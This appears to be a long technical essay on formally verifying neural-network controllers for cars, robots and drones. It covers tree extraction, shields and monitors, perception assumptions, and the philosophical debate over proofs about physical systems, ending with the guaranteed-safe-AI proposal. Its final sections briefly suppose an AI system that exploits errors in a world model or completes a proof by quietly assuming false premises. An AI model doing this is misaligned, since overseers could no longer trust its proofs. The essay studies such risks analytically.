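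The new gap function therefore compares the equations' prediction with the average next state over many repetitions. Sangeerth and colleagues prove that their bound on this average holds with a chosen probability, if the variance of the random effects has a known limit. To prevent collisions, the controller also has to allow for the spread around the average. A robot that drifts 10 cm to the left in half of its runs and 10 cm to the right in the other half has an average error of zero, but it may still hit a wall on either side. The reference system is again a simulator.

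### When the equations are learned

In model-based reinforcement learning, f may be a learned network, as in Gupta and Hwang's 2020 method. The verifier must then bound the outputs of two networks at each step, one for the action and one for the next state, and widen the result by a bound on the prediction error.

The average error from training cannot serve as this bound because it can hide large individual errors. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 over 10,000 recorded changes of state can come from 9,999 perfect predictions and a single error of 1. A proof that uses 0.01 as its limit would be wrong about that change. The largest error on separate test data is a better starting point, and the sampling theorem can be used to determine how far to trust it, provided that the new controller visits the same states as the test data.

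### The cost of caution

A proof is worthless if its disturbance bound is too small, but a bound that is too large can keep the system from doing its job. Suppose a delivery robot 40 cm wide follows a planned path, and at each step its controller removes 20% of any sideways deviation. If the disturbance can add up to 5 cm per step, the deviation can approach 5/0.2 = 25 cm to either side, so the robot needs a passage 90 cm wide. If the engineers double the bound to 10 cm to be safe, the proof is still correct, but the robot needs a passage 140 cm wide and has to stay out of most doorways.

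The bounds measured in these studies are often large enough to make safety harder to prove. For EDGAR, the fitted range for the position measurement was ±2.8 m along one axis, and the factor of three that captured every recording would make it ±8.5 m. If this range were treated as uncertainty about the car's true position, it would be impossible to prove that the car was in its own lane. In the pendulum study, adding the gap function shrank the set of starting states from which Sangeerth and colleagues could find a controller that kept the pendulum within its limits.

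Sangeerth and colleagues' TurtleBot example raises a further doubt. The gap function allows a position error of about 6 cm in each 0.01 s step, but the robot can travel at most 1 cm in that time. If the error always pushed the robot towards an obstacle, no controller could keep it away. They nevertheless report a controller that avoids the obstacles with the gap included, and the published figures do not show how.

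The bounds can also grow without limit over many steps. In some of the KUKA models, friction changes so steeply near zero speed that each increase in the calculated allowance for nonlinear effects led to a further increase, and the allowance diverged. Lützow and colleagues left uncertainty about the motor torque out of two of their three kinds of model for the same reason.

More accurate equations reduce the disturbance that engineers have to add to cover the measurements, as modelling the delay did for the robot arm, but they also make the closed loop harder to verify. Tang and Althoff treat this as the central trade-off. Engineers can also restrict the machine to conditions in which the gap is small, for example by lowering its top speed, and use a monitor to detect when it leaves them.

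Engineers can also obtain a proof by lowering Λ until the verifier succeeds, but this is worse than basing the proof on a measured bound. Readers can tell the two kinds of proof apart only if the engineers publish the measurements, the sampling procedure and the controller that was running during sampling.

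## What can be guaranteed for a controller nobody can explain

A verifier can prove that a controller is safe even if nobody understands how the controller works, because it calculates bounds on the network's actions from the weights, and these bounds hold over a whole region of inputs. Explanation methods usually start from a single decision. A common kind measures how strongly each input affects the output near one state, which can suggest why the network chose its action there but doesn't guarantee anything about its next action.

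Suppose a network computes a braking command u from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and the brightness g of the camera image, between 0 and 1:

`u = ReLU(30 − d) − 50·ReLU(g − 0.8)`

The car must brake, meaning a command of u ≥ 5, whenever the obstacle is 15 to 20 m away. At distance d = 20 and brightness g = 0.5, the command is 10. A small change in brightness has no effect there, so the explanation would be that the car brakes because of the distance and ignores the brightness. That is correct for this decision, but at the same distance in full glare (g = 1), the command drops to 0 and the car doesn't brake.

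A verifier finds the problem from the ranges alone. The first term lies in [10, 15] and the second subtracts between 0 and 10, so u lies in [0, 15], and the case d = 20, g = 1 is a counterexample. If g never exceeds 0.85, u is at least 7.5, so the requirement holds. Neither result requires an explanation of why the network reacts to glare.

### What explanations add

A verifier checks only the property and the input ranges that someone wrote down. If the engineers had thought brightness was irrelevant and fixed it at 0.5, the verifier would have returned "verified". An explanation of a decision at g = 0.9 would show that the controller brakes less as brightness increases, and an engineer who saw this would want to know why.

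Explanations can reveal an input that affects the controller's decisions without good reason, or suggest a requirement that nobody thought to specify. Once an engineer has written the requirement down, a verifier can check it over the whole region being verified. Marzari and colleagues also describe verification tools that list the unsafe regions of the state space instead of returning a single counterexample, so people can look for what those regions have in common.

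### Copying the network into a tree

Few networks are as easy to read as that formula, so researchers have tried copying networks into forms that people can read and a verifier can handle easily, such as short programs or decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the pole leaning left by more than one degree?", where each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions divide the states into boxes with one action each, so the verifier has no neurons to bound.

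The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make learned controllers easier to verify. Simply recording the network's decisions and fitting a tree to them works badly, because the tree's small errors lead it to states that the network never visited and the recording doesn't cover. VIPER works in rounds:

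1. It runs the system and records the states. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in later ones.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would take there, and adds the result to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new sample from all the data, in which important states appear more often.
4. It fits a new tree to this sample with a standard algorithm.
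5. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The importance of a state s is

`V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)`

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the controller takes action a now and then follows the network, and V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. For a cart that balances a pole, a wrong push might lower the expected reward from 200 to 199 when the pole is upright, but from 150 to 5 when it is about to fall. The second state would then get 145 times the weight, so the tree uses its limited number of questions where mistakes are expensive.

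On the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. An older method that counts all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also calculated how far a state can change before the tree's action changes, which took under 3 seconds per state. A network verifier of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for the same task on four states, and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have improved a lot since, so the tree's speed advantage is probably smaller now.

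In a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, a 31-node decision tree played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it.

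They examined the counterexample and found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action. They added one question at the top of the tree to correct it, and the proof then succeeded in under 5 seconds. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also worked, though this changes the plant rather than the controller. The first repair is a good argument for readable copies, since nobody could have corrected a neural network by hand this way.

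Larger trees lose much of this benefit. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules that led a deep tree to an action, but people can't work through the computation themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

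### A proof about the copy

The original network did not have the fault that the solver found in the Pong tree, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it has others. The proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network, so engineers benefit from the proof only if they replace the network with the tree.

A close copy of a controller may not be enough to guarantee that the controller is safe. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained teams of simulated drones to exchange messages while looking for three targets on a grid, then copied each drone's network into a decision tree. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. A verifier for probabilistic models calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision per episode, below the permitted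 1%.

An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the network may differ from its tree in 2.1% of them. In the worst case, every difference causes a collision, so the proved limit for the networks is

`0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2`

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this limit is useless, since no probability can exceed 1. The limit would fall to 1% only if the tree and the network differed in no more than about one step in 29,000.

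They turned to simulation instead and found that the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing, and they could have run the same test without any trees. Even the 0.3% for the trees is not a strict upper limit, because the calculation estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded runs.

The trees were more useful for diagnosis. The drones divided up roles in 69% of cases, short of the required 75%. The trees showed that the relevant decisions depended mainly on the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range. No input recorded which drone was responsible for which target, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest adding that input and retraining.

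Replacing the network with its copy can reduce performance. The tree for the running robot earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Xiong and Jagannathan found that simple controllers copied from a network often fail verification when the network has complex goals besides safety, so they designed their backup controllers separately.

Another option is to train a tree from the start, so that it doesn't have to match an existing controller. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify such trees and retrain the ones that fail, starting half of the training runs from states that led to a failure. They tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to swing back and forth to gain speed. Before retraining, none of their 12 trees provably reached the top within 200 steps from every starting position. After at most five rounds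 of retraining, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that did. Retraining only from ordinary starting states succeeded in 46 of 60, so including the failure states helped, but much of the improvement came from further training and repeated verification.

### No definition of a pedestrian

A decision tree is only as readable as its inputs. The Pong trees took the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas the original network took pixels. For a car with cameras, a safety property such as "never hit a pedestrian" has to refer to a pedestrian's position, but no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

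*Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit statement of what the output should be for each input. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), written rules can define a pedestrian only in part, so engineers specify the concept with training images. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adds that a rule defines a pedestrian in terms of other concepts, which would then need their own definitions in pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could determine without error where the pedestrians are in an image would already have solved the network's problem.

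Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, work around the missing definition by separating safety from the rest of the task. The learned controller receives the whole image and can use anything in it to earn reward. A separate object detector extracts only the positions of objects that matter for safety, and a controller monitor checks each proposed action against those positions. If the monitor rejects an action, the algorithm picks a safe one at random. For their experiments, they trained the detector on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background.

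The safety theorem has four assumptions:

- The detector reports the position of every safety-relevant object to within a distance ε.
- The starting state is safe, and after any series of safe actions at least one safe action remains.
- The equations for the plant allow every change of state that can happen.
- The model of the controller also allows everything the controller can do.

A known position error is easy to include in a proof. If ε is 0.5 m, the braking car from the first section has to brake at a measured distance of 27.5 m instead of 27 m. The theorem guarantees that the detected positions are always safe. The true positions are safe only if the detector is as accurate as assumed and the safety property leaves a margin for its error.

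Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simple two-dimensional tasks. An ordinary learner took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the task, and the monitored learner took none. The two learners earned about the same reward in three tasks, and the monitored learner earned much more in the fourth, a cruise control task (967 against 529).

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. This seems too optimistic for the first assumption. The objects in their tasks are simple drawings that always look alike. On a street, the detector may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. It then reports no position, and the monitor lets the car drive on. With this method, safety no longer depends on how the controller interprets the image, but the proof now depends on the detector, where the problem of defining a pedestrian remains.

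Fulton and colleagues suggest checking properties that can be stated without a definition, for example that objects don't vanish from one moment to the next. A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why this could matter. The sensors of an Uber self-driving car had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing how it classified her and could not predict her path, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). A rule that an object must keep its class from frame to frame would have flagged this, but it would not flag software that consistently labels a pedestrian as a plastic bag.

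Other researchers replace the missing definition with a model. CAMUS proposes verifying the network together with the simulator that generates its images, because the simulator's settings determine where each pedestrian is. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained an extra component to recognize whether an image has a given property and used its answer as a premise. They tried this on an Audi network that chooses a car's next waypoint. The first method defines only simulated pedestrians, and the second relies on another learned component that may be wrong.

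A verifier can also handle a camera if a learned model generates the images. Waite and colleagues did this for the car on the hill, with images of 20 × 30 pixels and a range of blur and contrast. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a model that generates an image from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. The proof covers every combination of conditions within stated ranges. In a colour version of an emergency braking task, for which nobody had published verification results before, the method could determine for over 80% of the state space whether the car was safe.

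A guarantee that relies on an image model holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful, as Akinwande and colleagues write. Engineers can instead measure perception errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines a conventional proof with measured error bounds that vary with the state. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the measurements being representative.

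### How long a proof lasts

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree with three nodes keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual 50 steps per second. The proof uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion.

König and colleagues trained 21 VIPER trees and 32 policies of their own kind on a similar task, then chose three of each with nearly perfect average rewards. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200, and for one policy the proof stopped after 27 steps. For two of the VIPER trees, they found runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test with 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of revealing the fault.

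A loop invariant would remove the time limit, but it is harder to find for an opaque controller. An engineer who writes a braking rule usually has an invariant in mind, such as always having room to stop. Nobody designs a trained network around such a condition, so a verifier often has to follow the loop step by step until it reaches the time limit or runs out of memory. In the pole task, retraining on counterexamples raised the average number of verified steps from 64 to at least 93, while the average reward fell from 496 to 423. In most attempts, the verifier ran out of memory after the retraining.

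A proof also no longer applies after retraining, because changing the weights produces a different controller. When engineers change a hand-written program, they can often see which parts of the proof are affected, but a training update typically changes many weights at once, and these small changes can add up to a different action. Fulton and colleagues cite the 737 MAX and the Uber crash as warnings against assuming that safety survives even small modifications.

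Engineers can verify the network again after every update, or they can prove in advance how far the weights can safely move. In the earlier one-neuron example, the controller is u = −w·ReLU(x) with an adjustable weight w, the next state is (1 − 0.5w)x, and states below 0.2 are unsafe. Training originally gave w = 1. If x starts in [1, 2], one step is safe for every w up to 1.6, but at w = 1.7 the state can drop to 0.15. Training can continue without a new proof of one-step safety as long as the software resets w to 1.6 whenever an update pushes it higher.

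*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for whole networks. It calculates an interval for every weight such that any network within the intervals avoids a given list of unsafe actions. After each update, it moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end. In two small grid worlds, this preserved safety on the original task while the network learned a new one. Networks trained with a common alternative, which only penalizes large changes to important weights, could forget the safe behaviour. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies similar regions of allowed weights to continual learning and to fine-tuning large general-purpose models.

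The method used by Anisimov and colleagues requires knowing which actions are unsafe in each state, which is feasible on a grid but much harder on a road. Its guarantee also covers only the original task. If a new task moves a hole in the ice, the network can avoid every action on the old list and still fall in. A shield has the advantage that its proof does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

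### Safe but useless

A car that never moves satisfies most properties about collisions. The monitored cruise control from 2018 never crashed when its model was accurate, but it usually lost the car ahead. Farooq and Iqbal's trees met all five safety limits, but their drones captured all three targets in only 44% of episodes, short of the required 50%.

Engineers therefore also need liveness requirements, which state that something desirable eventually happens. Xiong and Jagannathan reward a controller for keeping quantities such as a robot's speed above a threshold. The reward encourages this behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, whereas the proofs for the car on the hill guarantee that, in the model, the car reaches the top.

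A proof also doesn't show why a controller is safe. A verified network may avoid obstacles because it responds well to their distance, or because it always steers left and every obstacle in the proof model is on the right. Both networks are safe in the model, but only the first is likely to avoid an obstacle on the left.

Engineers can investigate this by widening one premise at a time until the proof fails. In the glare example, the proof holds for brightness up to 0.9. The engineers would then know that safe braking depends on a limit on glare, even if they never find out why, and they could measure how bright the camera images get.

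The guarantees available for an opaque controller differ in what they cover and in what voids them:

| Guarantee | Premises | What voids it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's action stays within limits for every input in a region | The chip computes what the verifier assumes | Retraining, or an input outside the region |
| The closed loop avoids unsafe states for a fixed time | The above, and the proof model includes the plant's behaviour and sensor errors | Retraining, a false premise, or running past the time limit |
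| The closed loop avoids unsafe states for all time | The same, with an invariant or certificate | Retraining or a false premise |
| A readable copy is safe | The copy is in control, and the proof model is right | Running the original network instead |
| The network and its shield are safe together | The shield's model and measurements are right, and a safe action always exists | Removing the shield or a false premise, but not retraining the network |
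| A camera-based learner keeps detected objects at a safe distance | The detector finds every relevant object to within ε, and the shield's other premises hold | For the true positions, a missed object or a larger error |
| A camera-based loop is safe for all images from a learned model | The model can generate every image the camera will produce, and the plant's equations are right | Retraining, or conditions the image model leaves out |
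| Retraining preserves safety on an old task | The list of unsafe actions is complete, and the weights stay within their intervals | A weight outside its interval, or a hazard missing from the list |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | Future runs resemble the sampled ones | A new controller or new operating conditions |

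## The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Most guarantees for a learned controller depend on an assumption about the physical world that no verifier can check. Some critics conclude that a proof is never about a machine. Philosophers and computer scientists first argued about this in the 1980s, over proofs about ordinary programs. A 2024 proposal to prove advanced AI systems safe revived the argument.

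### Smith's argument from models

On 5 October 1960, radar echoes from the rising moon led an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, to report a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

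Smith points out that programmers always work from an incomplete model of the problem. The designers of some traffic lights, for example, assumed that every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, but bicycles often don't. The programmer uses the same model to write both the program and its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. A proof of correctness shows that anything that obeys the program also meets the specification. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency", because the proof compares two formal descriptions without checking the model against the world. The station's designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification would probably have left it out too.

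A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer then forbids 1 as an answer, −1 and −14 still meet the specification.

Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. This is less true for machines now, because reachset conformance defines exactly when a safety proof about a model carries over to a physical system. His warning about simulation has held up better. He argued that a simulation cannot replace a real-world trial because programmers build it from the same kind of model, and ESA's simulations of the Schiaparelli landing failed in this way.

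He thought attempting a proof was useful because it forces programmers to state their model explicitly, which often reveals errors. He also thought modelling works best where people can define the relevant objects and properties in advance, as with the flight paths of arriving aircraft, and much less well where human intentions matter, as in a negotiation.

### Fetzer and his critics

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the stronger claim that a general and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure, from a program, which causes a physical computer to do something. He argued that mathematicians can prove theorems about algorithms, but people can learn what a physical computer does only from experience, which is never certain.

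One of his targets was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text alone. Barwise (1989) quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader complained that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. The word `plant` in a modern safety theorem can likewise mean either the physical system or a mathematical model of it.

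In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected mainly that nobody in the field claimed to give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and others had claimed this in substance. He added that only relative verification applies to physical systems and that, unlike absolute verification, it is not conclusive. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later took a position close to his. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

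Other critics addressed the argument itself. Barwise reports a reply by William Bevier and two co-authors, who conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart but considered the difference too small to matter. They argued that anyone who rejects the link between the two must also reject physics.

Barwise answered that program verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems have the form "if the model fits, the program works". Nobody can prove mathematically that the model fits, but people can have good evidence that it does. The evidence is unusually good for computers, because people build them and know how they work. It is much weaker for the rest of a system. An air traffic control program may compute exactly what its designers intended and still fail because they misjudged its surroundings or its users. Barwise thought users were far harder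 to model than computers or even the solar system.

In a later online discussion, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If so, he and Barwise agreed on the logic and disagreed only about how much a proof is worth when its premises are uncertain. The answer depends on the machine, so a general argument about symbols and physical things can't settle it.

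### What happened to verified systems

A practical case in the dispute was Viper, a British microprocessor that the Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Sellers marketed it as a verified chip. Cohn, who had carried out the proofs, thought the word "verified" needed qualifying. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she wrote that logical reasoning cannot apply to a chip or to a designer's intention, and that a proof can only relate two descriptions.

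The verification work revealed minor errors in two of Viper's models that the manufactured chips did not appear to share. Cohn suspected that the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This mismatch means that a flawless model would not have ruled out a faulty chip. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she translated a diagram into formulas, and she deduced plausible-looking results before finding the error through an unsystematic inspection. The most detailed proof, which covered the chip's arithmetic, was still unfinished and left out transistors and timing.

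The later record is more favourable. The operating system kernel seL4 has a proof for all its functions. Paulson (2025) reports in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the kernel's developers still test the parts that the proof takes for granted, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Paulson concludes from such projects that bugs do not turn up in verified code. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, Paulson (2025) gives the project's own list of assumptions, which includes the boot code and the hardware. The proved part seems to be reliable, as Fetzer's critics expected, and the remaining risk seems to lie in the assumptions, as Smith and Fetzer said it would.

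Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing, but he also explains why testing is weaker for software than for cars. After a short test drive, an experienced motorist can predict how a car will climb a steep hill. Software can work well in tests and still fail under an arbitrary condition, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

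A learned controller combines both kinds of system. The network is software, and can fail on a few isolated starting states out of millions. The behaviour of the brakes and tyres mostly changes gradually with speed, so a measurement at one speed helps predict their behaviour at nearby speeds. This is a good reason to use proofs for the network and measurements for the plant, although abrupt physical events, such as a robot's contact with a hard surface, need more care.

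### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They combine three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

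For a braking car, the world model is the proof model and the specification is the safety property. The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible. This amounts to requiring conformance for as much of the world as the AI system can affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the fundamental laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft and self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. This is generous, since one of their examples is work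 by Ivanov and others, whose verified racing cars hit walls because of a false assumption about reflected laser beams. Nobody had derived that assumption from physics, so level 3 would be fairer.

The proposal does allow for wrong models. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps should meet its specification with probability at least

`(1 − ε)ⁿ`

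A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Keeping this figure at 99% for the hour requires an ε of no more than about one in 3.6 million. Engineers would have to establish that bound by measurement, which by the 3/F rule would take about 11 million independent samples without an error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest equipping driverless cars with monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold, and with a backup system that has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions. This is the least controversial part of the proposal, since model monitors and shields already work this way.

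### Known laws and missing data

Critics of the proposal object that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide complete rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains. Physicists do not understand quantum gravity, for instance, but it has no noticeable effect on today's AI systems. A specification can require the system to stay within the domains where the theories hold.

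This reply is probably correct about physics, but it is of little use in a safety proof. Tyres obey known laws, but knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to determine whether a car brakes at 8 m/s² or 5 m/s². Engineers measure the grip of a wet road instead of calculating it from the behaviour of its particles. They use one approximation for a tyre and another for a steel beam, and they trust each because experiments have confirmed it within a certain range.

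Engineering models with known ranges of validity are a better answer to the critics. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without a complete description of matter. A braking car or a robot arm is similar because a few measurable quantities determine most of its behavior. However, the bridge figures are evidence only for a low failure rate, not for a guarantee against failure.

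The comparison with bridges is also weak because the people who tested the design rules for bridges wanted their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit a case that the rules do not cover. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without any such intention, because it favours controllers that benefit from errors in a model. A range of validity established with old controllers may therefore be too narrow for a new one, as it was for the robot arm that became unstable with optimized gains. The problem would be much worse with an AI system that can search for such errors far better than its engineers can.

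A second objection is that even a perfect theory predicts nothing without data about the present state. This can be a lot of data. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote, where they write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They suggest inferring such facts from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty, but do not explain how to do this for a human body.

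This objection is decisive against any proof that has to simulate a person in detail, but it is weak against the proof for the braking car, whose starting state is a distance and a speed. The starting state of a six-joint robot arm is six angles and six speeds, and the arm has sensors for all of them. The sensors can be wrong, but engineers can measure the size of the errors and widen the set of starting states to cover them.

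### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the 2024 proposal shifts the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time studying the possible threats directly.

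Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They write that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but whether this helps depends on how well the new question can be tested. The braking car now raises a question about one number, which engineers can measure on a test track. No experiment comes close to establishing that a chatbot will never give harmful advice, because that depends on everyone who might read the advice and what they might do with it.

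Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because a planner needs good predictions only for the plan it chooses and can correct mistakes along the way, while a proof has to cover everything that might happen. For example, most people can drive across a city without being able to write down a correct limit on what every other driver might do.

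They suggest specifying a set of actions that people might take instead of predicting one. The proof for the highway car does this by assuming only that other cars' acceleration stays within fixed limits. This works on a motorway because the controlled car can still drive usefully while staying safe under those limits. If a proof about a chatbot has to allow for readers doing anything with an answer, the chatbot may be provably harmless only if it doesn't answer.

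Machines that synthesize DNA raise the same choice between a broad property and a narrow one. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, give a narrower example, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of dangerous ones requires no model of the human body, but the proof would not cover any dangerous sequence that the list omits.

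Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This matters less than it may seem for a car or a robot arm, because verifying a neural network is also NP-complete and verifiers still succeed with small controllers. Today's closed-loop verifiers cannot handle a system with billions of weights in any case.

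Young's other argument uses information theory to show that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is incomplete. This applies fully to the chatbot, but not to the property that the distance to an obstacle never reaches zero, which concerns a physical quantity. Proving that property still does not prove that the car is harmless, since the car could stop short of an obstacle but on a railway crossing.

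Young proposes enforcing limits physically instead, so that they hold whatever the software does. If a robot's gripper has a moving mass of 5 kg and its gears prevent it from exceeding 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy never exceeds about 0.16 joules. The motors can still crush a hand against a table, so the arm also needs a limit on force. These limits also depend on physical assumptions, but an engineer can test a gearbox more easily than a model of everything the arm might do.

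### What certifiers accept

Aviation regulators treat a proof as one kind of evidence. For conventional airborne software, manufacturers follow the DO-178C standard, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognize. Since 2011, its supplement DO-333 has allowed them to replace some reviews and tests with proofs if they justify the assumptions. They still have to test the software on the type of computer the aircraft will use.

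The standard also calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network. Instead, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning has applicants define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the trained network before and after installing it on its hardware. A proof can help with part of this, for example by showing that small changes in the input never cause large changes in the output. The guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes an incremental approach and distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use.

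In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still considered the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, and listed adequate evidence for certification among the open challenges. Their case studies show how engineers combine proofs with other methods. In one, an underwater vehicle follows pipes or cables through currents that its designers only partly understand. The team used a diagram to break its general safety claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. It verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret sonar images, validated models in simulation, and added monitors to run during the mission.

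In an argument of this kind, a proof might support the claim that the vehicle avoids obstacles as long as the current stays below half a metre per second. The proof can't show that the current does stay below that speed, so an assessor who accepts it still has to ask for measurements from the site.

### Cheaper proofs and physical premises

Proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects could attempt them. The original verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training AI systems to do much of this specialized work, and AI systems have since become much better at it, which reduces the human work a proof requires. Engineers do not have to trust the system that writes a proof, because a short and simple program can check the proof. Such a proof might show that a program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

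A proof about software doesn't measure anything physical, however easy it is to produce. If the braking strength in a proof's model is wrong, any further proofs from the same model will contain the same error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also write the models, but they expect that ensuring accurate predictions would be one of the main challenges. Checking those predictions requires data from the physical system.

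Proofs that are quick and easy to repeat could still help engineers find out which measurements they need. A team with the resources for only one proof has to settle on its premises early, but one that can repeat the proof overnight could try it with weaker brakes, a slower computer or a less accurate distance sensor, and see which change makes the proof fail first. It could also redo the proof whenever the network changes or a test on a wet road gives a new figure.

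If an AI system is allowed to adjust the premises as well as search for the proof, it can complete the proof by assuming the car's brakes are better than they are. A proof checker would accept the result, because the reasoning is valid. Someone therefore has to settle the premises before the search begins, or compare any new ones with measurements afterwards.
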